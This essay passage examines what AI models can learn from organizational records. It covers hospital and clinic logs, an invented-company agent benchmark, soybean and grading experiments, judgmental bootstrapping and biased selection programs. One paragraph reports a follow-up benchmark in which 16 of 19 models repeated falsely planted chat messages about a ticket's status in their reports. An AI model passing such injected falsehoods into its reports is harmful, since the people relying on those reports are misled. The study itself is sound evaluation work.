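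When an event is recorded, the form limits what the record can contain. Many fields offer a fixed list, and the worker has to choose the closest option even if none fits. Other fields hold something slightly different from what their names suggest. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the date beside a diabetes code is when a doctor made the diagnosis, not when the disease began. The billing code for a visit may also reflect the insurer's payment rules more than the patient's reason for coming.

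A lot of work also happens outside the system. Ngin, in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, found that most of nurses' administrative documents go into the patient's medical record, while most of their clinical ones don't, although nurses find the clinical ones more useful for their work. A model trained on the medical record would learn from the documents that mattered less to the nurses.

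*Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, a company position paper (Avini and Trez, 2026), claims that decisive knowledge in businesses tends to be in chat threads, voice notes and scraps of meetings. The claim is a premise for the company's product design and the paper doesn't measure it, but it's plausible. A company could train a model on its chats as well as its tables, though the model would still miss a conversation in a corridor.

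### Good reasons for bad records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel thought carelessness was the least interesting explanation for gaps like these. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), the German translation of a 1967 chapter, describes an attempt to find out how a psychiatric clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The researchers planned to get the answer from the clinic's files.

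The researchers had 661 cases and free access to the files, but the files often lacked the information they needed. They replaced their coders with people who had sociology degrees and let them make inferences, but still got answers to few of their questions. The coders could read a patient's sex directly from 99.5% of the files and the name of the clinician at the intake interview from 99.7%. They could read the patient's occupation from only 39%, and the patient's motivation for therapy, which might well have affected the clinic's choice, from 28%.

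The records were incomplete partly because some information takes time to collect. A clinician can note a patient's sex at a glance, while a job history takes longer. But Garfinkel didn't think a bigger budget would solve the problem, because the staff had patients to see and were collecting information for future purposes that nobody could specify. Writing frankly in the records could also harm a career.

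Even clinicians who took the forms seriously could not always fill them in accurately. Sometimes either answer to a yes-or-no question would be misleading. A clinician could explain this in the margin, but there were so many such questions and cases that they would never stop writing notes. So a helpful clinician chose one of the answers, even though it misrepresented the case. A small change in the clinic's procedures could also change what a term on the form referred to, while the printed words stayed the same. A model trained on ten years of entries would treat the term as having one meaning throughout, unless someone supplied information about the change.

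Garfinkel's main explanation is that staff gathered material for the files in case the clinic might one day have to show that it had treated a patient properly. Their notes could be brief and patchy because they expected the reader to be another clinician, who knew how the clinic worked and could build an account from hints. Garfinkel compares the notes to remarks among people who already know what the conversation is about. Clinicians could easily use files that researchers found hopeless as a source of statistics.

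This is common outside clinics too. Trace also discusses a study of police officers and auditors in which Pentland and John Van Maanen concluded that the impression a record makes on outsiders generally matters more to the organization than its technical use. Some workers even change what they record because they know who will read it.

Garfinkel contrasted the clinic's files with a record of installment payments, which anyone who knows the standard terms can read correctly. By that standard, the payments office has a good log of who approved what and when. But an outsider trying to tell from the log whether Clerk A was avoiding the limit is in the same position as the researchers at the clinic. A language model trained on many accounting texts would start with some of the background an outsider lacks, but without knowledge of this office.

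### When the timing says more than the result

But gaps and odd timings can be informative if they reflect what an expert was thinking. Agniel and colleagues tested this on the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they tried to predict whether a patient would be alive about three years later. One set of predictions used the test result. The other instead used the hour and day of the order and, for repeat tests, the time since the previous one. Both also used the patient's age, sex and race.

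For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with the patient's chances of survival, regardless of its result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

White blood cell counts show how this can happen.

| Time of test | Result | Alive about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 p.m. | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
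| 4 p.m. | Abnormally high | 91.4% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a blood test at 4 a.m. is a sign that someone was worried, even if the result is normal. The hour itself doesn't harm the patient. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explains part of the link between the hour of a test and how patients fare, but not all of it.

The comparison is limited because each prediction used only one kind of test, while a doctor looks at many results together. It is still good evidence that a log can reflect judgments nobody wrote down. The record has no field for a doctor's worry about a patient, and the doctor might struggle to explain it, but a model can learn something about that worry from the timestamp.

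Developers of medical models now take this into account. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors test more often as a disease gets worse, and that the pattern of missing tests may carry information about the patient.

A timestamp alone isn't enough to determine what a model has learned. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, describes a similar problem with human researchers, who saw blood sugar rise and fall over 24 hours in the records of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the pattern came from hospitals testing the sicker patients more often.

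Such a signal also depends on people still working as they did before. If a hospital started testing everyone's blood at 4 a.m., the time of a test would no longer indicate a doctor's concern, and predictions that relied on it would get worse. The same would happen if the hospital let the model decide when to order tests, because the timestamps would then reflect the model's decisions instead of the doctors' concern.

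### Sales lost to "timing"

If the relevant knowledge is somewhere in a company's records, a capable AI agent might find it without any interviews. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested this in September using a benchmark built by their employer, Eon. The benchmark generates an invented company and simulates its sales, support and other systems. The company in the test sold financial technology and had 2,500 potential sales, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls.

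One question concerns a customer who decided against an additional purchase. The salesperson had to pick a reason from a fixed list and chose "Timing revisit next year." But on a recorded call, someone at the customer said its board had canceled the purchase because of an outage, referring to the outage by the customer's latest urgent support ticket. An agent that reads only the sales system will answer that the problem was timing. To answer correctly, an agent has to find the remark among the calls, look up the ticket and work out how much money was lost.

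Another question is what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows zero. But on a call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to 15, and admitted that this wasn't in the paperwork. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, so the company owed it the full 15%.

Gruenbaum and colleagues combined six language models with two agent programs, one of which could run code, and gave each of the 12 resulting agents three attempts at eight questions.

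| What the agent had to work out | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| An answer that depended on a remark in a call (four questions) | 54 of 144 |
| A total, using the unstated method of an old report | 12 of 36 |
| Which of two conflicting amounts the company relied on | 7 of 36 |
| Which of several renewal offers a customer had signed | 1 of 36 |
| Who had the most open planned work, when an old project was still in the system | 0 of 36 |

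The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1 and couldn't run code, was right in 18 of its 24 attempts. Four of the six models got no more than 6 of 24 right with either program. The agents' trouble wasn't with calculation. The four strongest models got between 22 and 25 of 27 other questions right when they could run code, and for those questions, the question itself or a company document stated every rule.

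The questions in the last two rows of the table are the hardest, and the agents answered them correctly only once in 72 attempts. (The abstract gives 84, but 12 agents with three attempts at each of two questions make 72.) No remark on a call pointed to the answer, so the agent had to notice that one project had stopped changing on a certain date, or that only one offer was still valid on the day the customer signed. The four strongest agents used fewer tools on these two questions than on any of the others and never declined to answer. They seem to have found a plausible record and stopped looking.

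The benchmark can't show how often knowledge is hidden this way in real companies, because all the results come from one invented company. Nobody measured how well a person would do with the same systems. The important remarks are also artificial. A program added each one to the end of a call about something else, and a real customer might never have mentioned the outage to the salesperson. The four questions about calls test relational knowledge at most, since somebody states the facts aloud.

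Agents can also go wrong by trusting informal records too much. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same product, tested 19 models with planted chat messages that gave a false status for a support ticket, and 16 of them repeated it in their reports. A rule like "believe the conversation over the form" would have helped with the lost sale but failed here.

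The missing knowledge in the September test was small. Gruenbaum and colleagues compare it to what an employee picks up in the first few weeks, such as which system has the right amount and when the planning moved to a new project. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (August 2026) isolates the effect of such knowledge by giving agents identical instructions with or without a short file of an organization's private conventions. The agents scored close to zero on its calibration tasks without the file. Gruenbaum and colleagues likewise propose giving agents a written store of the facts that employees know, which someone would have to collect by asking the employees. They haven't yet tested one.

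## Experiments comparing stated rules with learned behavior

Researchers have been comparing rules elicited from experts with learning from logged behavior since the 1970s, but few have tested both on the same task and counted the mistakes. As late as 1995, two researchers who wanted to run such a test knew of only one real precedent, a study about soybeans.

### Soybean diseases

A group at the University of Illinois developed two sets of rules for an expert system that would diagnose soybean diseases for growers. The group based one set on plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis, and used a program to derive the other from a few hundred diagnoses the pathologists had made. Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe both sets and how well they performed in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983).

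A stated rule separates important signs from confirming ones. For powdery mildew, the important signs are a date in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaves. Dry weather and a normal or high temperature help confirm it. The important signs make up 80% of the score and the confirming signs 20%, so a plant with all the important signs and one of the two confirming signs scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system names the disease with the highest score and lists any others within 0.2 of it as alternatives.

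The group tried both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| Result | Stated rules | Rules learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease came first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease came first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The experts' rules did much better in the second row than in the first. They nearly always had the right disease on the list but often ranked it too low. That suggests the pathologists could say which signs went with which disease, and that the errors came from how much each sign counted. Some of those errors may not have been the pathologists' fault, since the researchers assumed the 80/20 split.

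The learned rules could be strange. A person describing purple seed stain would probably mention purple seeds, but the learned rule has two alternative conditions, and one requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whatever their color. Presumably no other disease in the training cases fitted that description. A grower whose field had a new seed disease could easily get the wrong diagnosis.

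Michie's account gives different numbers, with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. The stated rules came from the pathologist Barry Jacobsen and got 83% of the cases right, while the learned rules got all but one right. Jacobsen then worked hard on the stated rules, with a computer to help, and raised their accuracy to 93%, but finally gave them up and used the learned rules for reference.

The two accounts shouldn't be merged. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passes on a note and letters by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham that explain part of the difference. The public data files contain 19 diseases and 376 test cases, as in Michie's account, but the group's 1980 report left out four of the diseases, which reduced the test to 340 cases. Edwards also tried some of the stated rules by hand on the public files and couldn't reproduce the published results. The files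 also had errors. In 144 cases the plant was recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, probably because someone had swapped "yes" and "no." Correcting the errors made little difference to Edwards's own analysis.

The result of such a comparison can depend on which cases are used to test the rules. Edwards found that for phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologist's stated rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low. The cases in the public files fit the learned rule, but another set of cases from Michalski fit the pathologist's. Edwards couldn't tell which was correct.

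It is also unclear how much the machine learned by itself, because the group, which included plant pathologists, had already chosen 41 things to record about each plant, such as the month, the rainfall and whether leaf spots had yellow halos. Most logs aren't prepared this way. The payments office's log, for instance, has no column for purchases, which a program would need to learn the $5,000 rule properly.

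### Students grading lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, similarly objected that the contest was really between experts with a machine and experts without one, since the soybean program had received background knowledge from experts. They ran a test in which the learning programs got no such help.

Business students each gave about 95 invented lecturers a final grade on a five-point scale, based on four scores for things like teaching method and attitude toward students. They then wrote down how they had decided on the grades, preferably as if-then rules. The learning programs trained on 70% of a student's grades and predicted the remaining 30%, and the student's own rules were tested on the same 30%.

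| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.319 |
| Weighted sum of the four scores | 0.533 |
| Program that compares each lecturer with past examples | 0.551 |
| The student's own rules | 1.269 |

Mean squared error is the gap between the predicted grade and the real one, squared and then averaged. An error of 1.269 means that the rules were typically off by a little more than one grade, and 0.319 means that the network was off by about half a grade. The network did better than the rules for every one of the 14 students. (The averages in the paper seem to come from dividing by 15. Dividing by 14 gives about 0.34 and 1.36, which leaves the comparison as it was.)

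The weighted sum uses only one weight for each score, yet it beat the rules for 13 of the 14 students. Most of them were probably doing something fairly simple, like adding up the scores and giving some more weight than others. If-then rules are an awkward way to express that. Four scores with five possible values each make 625 combinations, and the average student wrote about 13 rules to cover them. A student who had written "I add up the scores, and teaching method counts double" might have done much better.

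The students were not experts either, as Ben-David and Mandel point out, and their first draft of the rules was final. Of 60 students who heard the instructions, 39 did the grading and only 14 finished the rules to their own satisfaction. Grading took most of them less than 20 minutes, and writing the rules took most over an hour. This is more evidence that eliciting rules is a bottleneck, but it doesn't show how good the rules would have been after a few rounds of testing. In Michie's account of the soybean experiment, revising the stated rules closed more than half of the gap between them and the learned ones.

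### Tutoring transcripts

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models. The task was to reply to a child who had just made a mistake in math.

An earlier team had done most of the groundwork. It interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned their answers into a three-step framework, in which the tutor identifies the type of error, picks a strategy, and decides what the strategy is meant to achieve. The team also took 700 extracts from real tutoring chats, each ending with a student's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and asked expert teachers how they would have replied instead.

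Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these extracts, with both replies, to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to write out the experts' thinking. A typical answer lists eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" near the start.

They then tested this guidance against the framework from the interviews. First, GPT-4o replied to new mistakes with one or the other in its prompt, then rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. Replies based on the transcript guidance scored 0.246 points higher. When GPT-4o wrote guidance without seeing any transcripts, the replies were about as good as with the interview framework, so the improvement seems to have come from the transcripts.

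In the second test, 456 people with no experience tutoring math wrote the replies themselves. They were in five groups, each with different guidance or none. The table gives the average distance between their ratings and the experts' for three of the groups, counting only usefulness and caring.

| Guidance | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.43 |
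| Guidance from transcripts | −0.09 |

The guidance from transcripts narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the framework did. Nearly all of the advantage was in tone. Novices who had read the guidance wrote replies that were much more caring, but any difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. Cho and colleagues think the replies were more caring because the guidance makes encouragement a separate step, while the framework lists "Encourage the student" as one of many options.

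Another weakness of the framework is that it lists kinds of error and kinds of strategy but doesn't say which strategy suits which error. It reads more like a set of labels for sorting replies than like advice. The interviews in the surgery studies described earlier were meant to bring out those decisions, and guidance that included them might have done better against the guidance from transcripts. Two web pages of general tips on correcting students in any subject also did about as well overall as the transcript guidance, though the transcript guidance scored higher on usefulness, by 0.4 points against one page and 0.6 against the other.

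Another concern is that GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first test and rated everything. Cho and colleagues checked this fairly thoroughly. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their overall scores mostly agreed with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71). The advantage over the framework also remained when two Claude models from 2025 did all of this work instead. But with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, the interview framework produced better replies.

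The biggest difference from an ordinary company is that the transcripts included expert replies, and GPT-4o was told which ones they were. The tutoring service's own records contained only the novices' replies, and a model trained on those would have learned to tutor like a novice. The expert replies existed because someone had asked expert teachers for them. Asking for replies takes up experts' time, as an interview does, but it's an easier request because the expert only has to answer the child, without explaining the answer.

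### A support assistant trained on past chats

The study with the most realistic records didn't include any stated rules to compare them with. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 human customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with their software. Some agents got an AI assistant that read the chat and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore.

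A software firm had trained the assistant, a version of the language model GPT-3, on the company's past chats, labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The firm gave extra weight to chats by top performers, hoping the model would learn things they did but couldn't explain, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. It then trained the model further to prefer replies that showed empathy or offered the right documentation, and to avoid unprofessional language.

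Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, from about two. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six months. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

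This is what one would expect if the assistant was passing on good agents' habits to everyone else. That would also explain why the text of weaker agents' chats became more like that of stronger agents, and why agents kept some of their gains during the assistant's outages. Managers chose who got the assistant first, so the groups may have differed at the start, but the researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this.

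Still, nobody built a version of the assistant from interviews with the top performers, so the study can't show that the chats taught it more than interviews would have. The assistant also linked to the company's internal documents, so part of its help came from material people had deliberately written down.

The best agents followed the suggestions more and more, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if top agents contribute less of their own, later models will have less to learn from when new problems come up.

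### What counted as success

These studies defined a good result very differently. Ben-David and Mandel checked whether a method could predict the grades a student had already given. The soybean group checked whether a rule's diagnosis matched the one on file. In the tutoring study, a language model gave marks, and in the support study, the main measure was problems solved per hour.

Learning from behavior has a built-in advantage when success means matching what people did, because the model trains on the same kind of decisions it is tested on. Suppose a student means to ignore a lecturer's attitude but gives friendly lecturers better grades anyway. A network trained on those grades will learn to favor friendly lecturers and will score well for it. The student's rule to ignore attitude will score worse, even though it accurately states what the student intended.

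The same thing would happen in the payments office. If an analyst tested the stated rule and a learned model on last year's log, the rule would lose marks for sending the chairs to a second approver, and the model would get full marks if it passed both bills, as Clerk A did.

Such tests still have a use. Ben-David and Mandel asked the students to describe their own grading, so comparing the descriptions with the grades was the right way to test whether they could. But that comparison doesn't show whether the grades were any good.

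Michie describes a student, Helmut Braun, who was building a program to forecast the Dow Jones stock index. Braun tried training it on a professional forecaster's past predictions and, separately, on the index's actual movements. Michie thought that training on the actual movements would generally produce the better program.

Chess endgames are another example where programs can be checked against the truth, because a computer can work out the correct answer for every position. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan spent months writing a program for one such problem by hand. A learning program then produced one in 34 seconds that was just as accurate and ran five times as fast, though it depended on 49 features that people had worked out for it. A chess master who looked at the learned program could not understand it.

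Ratings can also be hard to interpret. In the tutoring study, GPT-4o's replies scored higher than the experts' when it was given the guidance from transcripts. This may be a real improvement, since a model can outperform the people it copies. It may also mean that the rater gives warm replies higher scores.

Results such as solved problems or satisfied customers are closer to what a company wants, but the choice of result matters. Customer satisfaction barely changed in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment at Alibaba with a different assistant, agents given the assistant finished chats sooner and got higher customer ratings. The study suggests that a company that counts only solved problems may miss part of the benefit. A company could miss harm in the same way. For example, if the payments office gave extra weight to the clerks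 who processed the most invoices per hour, Clerk A would be one of them.

### Rare cases, forbidden acts and changed policies

Average results on ordinary cases are very weak evidence about rare ones. The four diseases that the soybean group left out of its 1980 report had only 17 training cases between them. The learned rules may have worked for those too, since in Michie's account they missed only one plant out of 376. In customer support, the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents hadn't seen often but which appeared in enough old chats for it to learn from. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion.

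An interviewer can ask about a case that has never happened. A clerk can say she would telephone a supplier even over a $50 invoice without ever having seen a fraud that small. However many past invoices a log holds, it may not include such a case, and a test drawn from that log would then miss it too.

Forbidden acts are even harder to test. If the log contains no payments to relatives' firms, a model that would make one and a model that wouldn't will get the same score. In the support study, the firm supplemented the chats with extra training to limit unprofessional language, which required someone to decide what counted as unprofessional.

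Policy changes cause the opposite problem, because the log is full of cases that were right under the old policy. Ben-David and Mandel split each student's grades at random, so their test did not measure what happens when a student's judgment changes after training. If the payments office raises its limit to $7,500, a model trained on last year's log will still require a second approval for a $6,000 invoice, and a test on last year's invoices will count this as correct. The support company's managers met each agent weekly and might explain a tax change or a new software bug. Agents could use that advice immediately, but a model trained on older chats couldn't have learned it.

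An office could write the missing test cases itself, such as an invoice from a clerk's brother-in-law, a $6,000 purchase made the day after the limit changed, and a desk order split in two. Past records can't supply the right answers to these cases, so someone would have to ask the head of payments.

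## Which past errors a model repeats

A model trained on the payments office's log will repeat some of the clerks' mistakes and drop others, depending largely on whether the mistakes were random or all in the same direction. This difference comes from the objective that imitation learning maximizes.

### The training objective

For each row of the log, the model gives every possible action a probability, and training makes this sum as large as possible:

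> log p(action 1 | situation 1) + log p(action 2 | situation 2) + ... + log p(action N | situation N)

N is the number of rows, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the action the clerk took. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the sum drops sharply if the model assigns a probability near zero to something a clerk did.

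Suppose 100 of the rows are cleaning bills that all look alike. The clerks entered tax code A on 80 of them and code B on 20. If the model gives code A probability p, these rows add 80 log p + 20 log (1 − p) to the sum.

| Probability the model gives code A | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| 50% | −69.3 |
| 80% | −50.0 |
| 90% | −54.5 |
| 99% | −92.9 |

The best value is 80%, code A's share of the log, regardless of which tax code is correct. (The slope of the expression, 80/p − 20/(1 − p), is zero when p is 0.8.) For any number of actions, given enough data and a flexible enough model, the optimum gives each action a probability equal to its share of the log in that situation.

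### Two offices with the same log

The model still has to turn its probabilities into a decision. It can sample, which means choosing code A for about 80% of new bills and code B for the rest. Or it can always choose the most likely code. Developers usually control this with a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises code A from 80% to about 94%. Near zero, it almost always chooses code A.

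In one hypothetical version of the office, code A is correct and the clerks make random errors on 20% of the bills. In another, code B is correct, and 80% of the entries are wrong because the clerks misread the tax rule in the same way.

| Correct code | Clerks' errors | Errors of a model that samples | Errors of a model that takes the commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | Almost none |
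| B | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The setting that removes random errors makes the systematic error worse. The two offices also have identical logs, so somebody has to look up the tax rule to determine which office a model is in.

The "almost" in the table matters when a situation is rare. If the log holds only five bills of some kind and clerks have a one-in-five chance of slipping on each, the slips have about a 6% chance of outnumbering the correct entries. With 25 bills, the chance is less than one in 2,000.

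Which errors a model repeats also depends on which cases it treats as the same situation. Suppose one clerk made all 20 wrong entries. If the log includes names, the model can learn that this clerk uses code B, and it will repeat the mistake whenever it fills in for that person. Without the names, the model learns the correct code because the other clerks' entries outnumber the wrong ones. Removing a column can therefore improve a model, even though the model then predicts the log less accurately.

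### Models that beat the people they copy

Psychologists found decades ago that a simple model of an expert could be more accurate than the expert. They called the method bootstrapping, or judgmental bootstrapping to distinguish it from a statistical technique of the same name.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each used personality test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a model by finding the weights on the 11 test scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. Although the patients' real diagnoses weren't used to build the models, 86% of the models agreed with those diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more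 accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation was that a tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently from one day to the next, while a formula gives the same answer every time.

The improvement was small, though. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model's. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The gap wasn't larger because the psychologists noticed some real patterns that a weighted sum can't express. By Goldberg's figures, inconsistency alone would have lowered their correlation from 0.31 to about 0.24, and noticing these patterns raised it to 0.28. The models lost this skill along with the inconsistency.

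The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the real diagnoses, which was better than a model of a typical psychologist. A model of the average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already canceled most of the random error. A formula fitted to the real diagnoses reached 0.46, and the gap suggests that the psychologists shared some wrong ideas about which scores mattered. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions, a model of their judgments will reproduce them.

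Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether the models had captured the experts' skill and left out the noise by comparing them with models that had randomly generated weights. Dawes fixed in advance only whether a higher score should count for or against the prediction. The table gives the average correlation with the true answer in five studies, starting with Goldberg's.

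| Who judged what | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists, psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students, other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students, the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Admissions committee, later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Volunteers, the value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

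The models of the judges always predicted better than the judges, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better. So the experts' weights added little. According to Dawes, people contributed their knowledge of which variables to look at and whether each was positively or negatively related to the outcome.

Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample, and then rated how severe the disease was. The overall rating didn't predict how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did. A model that copied the ratings would also have failed to predict survival, even though the doctors had noticed the right features. This fits Michie's observation that experts find it easier to name the important measurements than to state a whole rule.

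Later studies mostly confirm that models of judges do better than the judges, though not by much. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. The models were more accurate in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Greater consistency among experts would explain this, but Kaufmann and Wittmann didn't find clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.

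### Chess players with different weaknesses

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found the same effect in neural networks. They trained models to predict the next move in human chess games from a public website. They gave the models only the text of the games, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

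At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that samples in proportion to its training data can't beat the best player it learned from. At low temperature, the model's choice of move is in effect a vote among the players, so if one weak player in ten would blunder away a queen in some position, the other nine outvote that player.

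Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

The third model never got clearly above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that weak players make many different mistakes, while players around 1500 make more of the same ones. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in the data that included stronger players. That is what one would expect if voting removes only the errors that players don't share, but it isn't conclusive, because stronger players may also vary less because they find the best move more often.

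Random error is now the easiest of these faults to fix. A developer can lower the temperature, or have the model answer several times and take the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature improved language models' answers on a reading test. Neither method gives the model knowledge that the people in the log lacked, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

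### St George's Hospital Medical School

*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes a computer program that decided which applicants to interview at St George's, a medical school in London. A staff member wrote it in the late 1970s to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors.

The programmer, Dr. Franglen, studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. In December 1986, two senior lecturers at the school told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with names that didn't sound European.

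The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities got lower scores regardless of their academic record. The commission found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Franglen wrote and tuned the program by hand, so it wasn't machine learning in the modern sense, but the aim was the same as in imitation learning, to match the recorded decisions as closely as possible. The editorial points out that the program reproduced the selectors' existing bias and added no new bias. The close match must have looked like success, but it was part of the problem because it preserved that bias.

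The program probably made the selection more consistent. One selector's bad mood or another's liking for rowing would largely cancel out, but the prejudice remained because enough of the selectors shared it.

The discrimination at St George's was in a program that people could read. The commission criticized the staff because many of them didn't know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. If the program had been a neural network, they would have learned little from reading it and would have needed to compare the scores of otherwise similar applicants to find the bias. According to the editorial, St George's also admitted a larger share of ethnic minority students than most other London medical schools. At one of the others, only 5% of students had names that didn't sound European, against 12% at St George's. Those schools may have been discriminating more,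 but they had no program in which people could find the evidence.

A more capable model doesn't solve this, because it estimates the selectors' preferences, including their prejudices, more accurately. In the tax-code example, a modern language model may have been trained on the tax rules and could flag clerks' entries that conflict with them. But training it on the log works against this, since 80% of the rows contain the wrong code. An office would make better use of the model's knowledge of tax by having it check the log than by training it to reproduce the log.

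### Learning from results instead of choices

A company could try to avoid copying its staff's biases by training a model on how their decisions turned out. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company that did something similar with applications for software-engineering jobs. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict which candidates would get a job offer. Candidates had to get past a résumé screener and then do well in interviews to receive an offer, so the training data reflected both the screeners' choices and the interviewers' opinions.

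In Cowgill's experiment, the model randomly overrode experienced screeners' decisions about whom to interview, without the candidates or interviewers knowing. Candidates whom the model chose but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates both had chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and were more productive once hired. More of them than usual lacked an elite degree, a referral or a previous job.

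This seems to contradict the St George's case, since the company's screeners were biased against such candidates and the model learned from data they helped create. Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were also inconsistent. They occasionally interviewed someone they would normally have rejected, and the model could learn from how that person did.

Suppose a screener always chooses between a candidate from a famous university, who has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and one from an unknown college, who has a 60% chance. The screener prefers the famous university but sometimes picks the other candidate on a whim. The log records only who got an offer, so a candidate the screener rejected counts the same as one who failed the interview.

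| How often the screener picks the unknown college | Offers per 100 candidates from the unknown college | Offers per 100 candidates from the famous university | Whom the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30 | Always the famous university |
| 20% of the time | 12 | 24 | Always the famous university |
| 40% of the time | 24 | 18 | Always the unknown college |

In the middle row, the model is worse than the screener because it never picks the stronger candidate, whom the screener picked one time in five. In the last row, the screener still prefers the famous university but makes enough exceptions for the model to learn that the preference is a mistake. With these chances of passing, the model switches to the unknown college when the screener picks it more than a third of the time.

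If the log recorded only whom the screener chose to interview, the model would pick the candidate from the famous university in every row. Inconsistent decisions help a model correct a bias only if the data also includes some information about their results.

Cowgill also shows that the models with the most potential to correct a bias tend to fit past decisions poorly, because those decisions were noisy. A company that chooses projects by how well a model predicts past decisions could easily reject the useful ones. The experiment covered one job in one location. At a company with more consistent screeners, the model might have made things worse.

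### When the records measure the wrong thing

A company that trains on results also assumes that it has recorded the right result. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores could get more help managing their illnesses.

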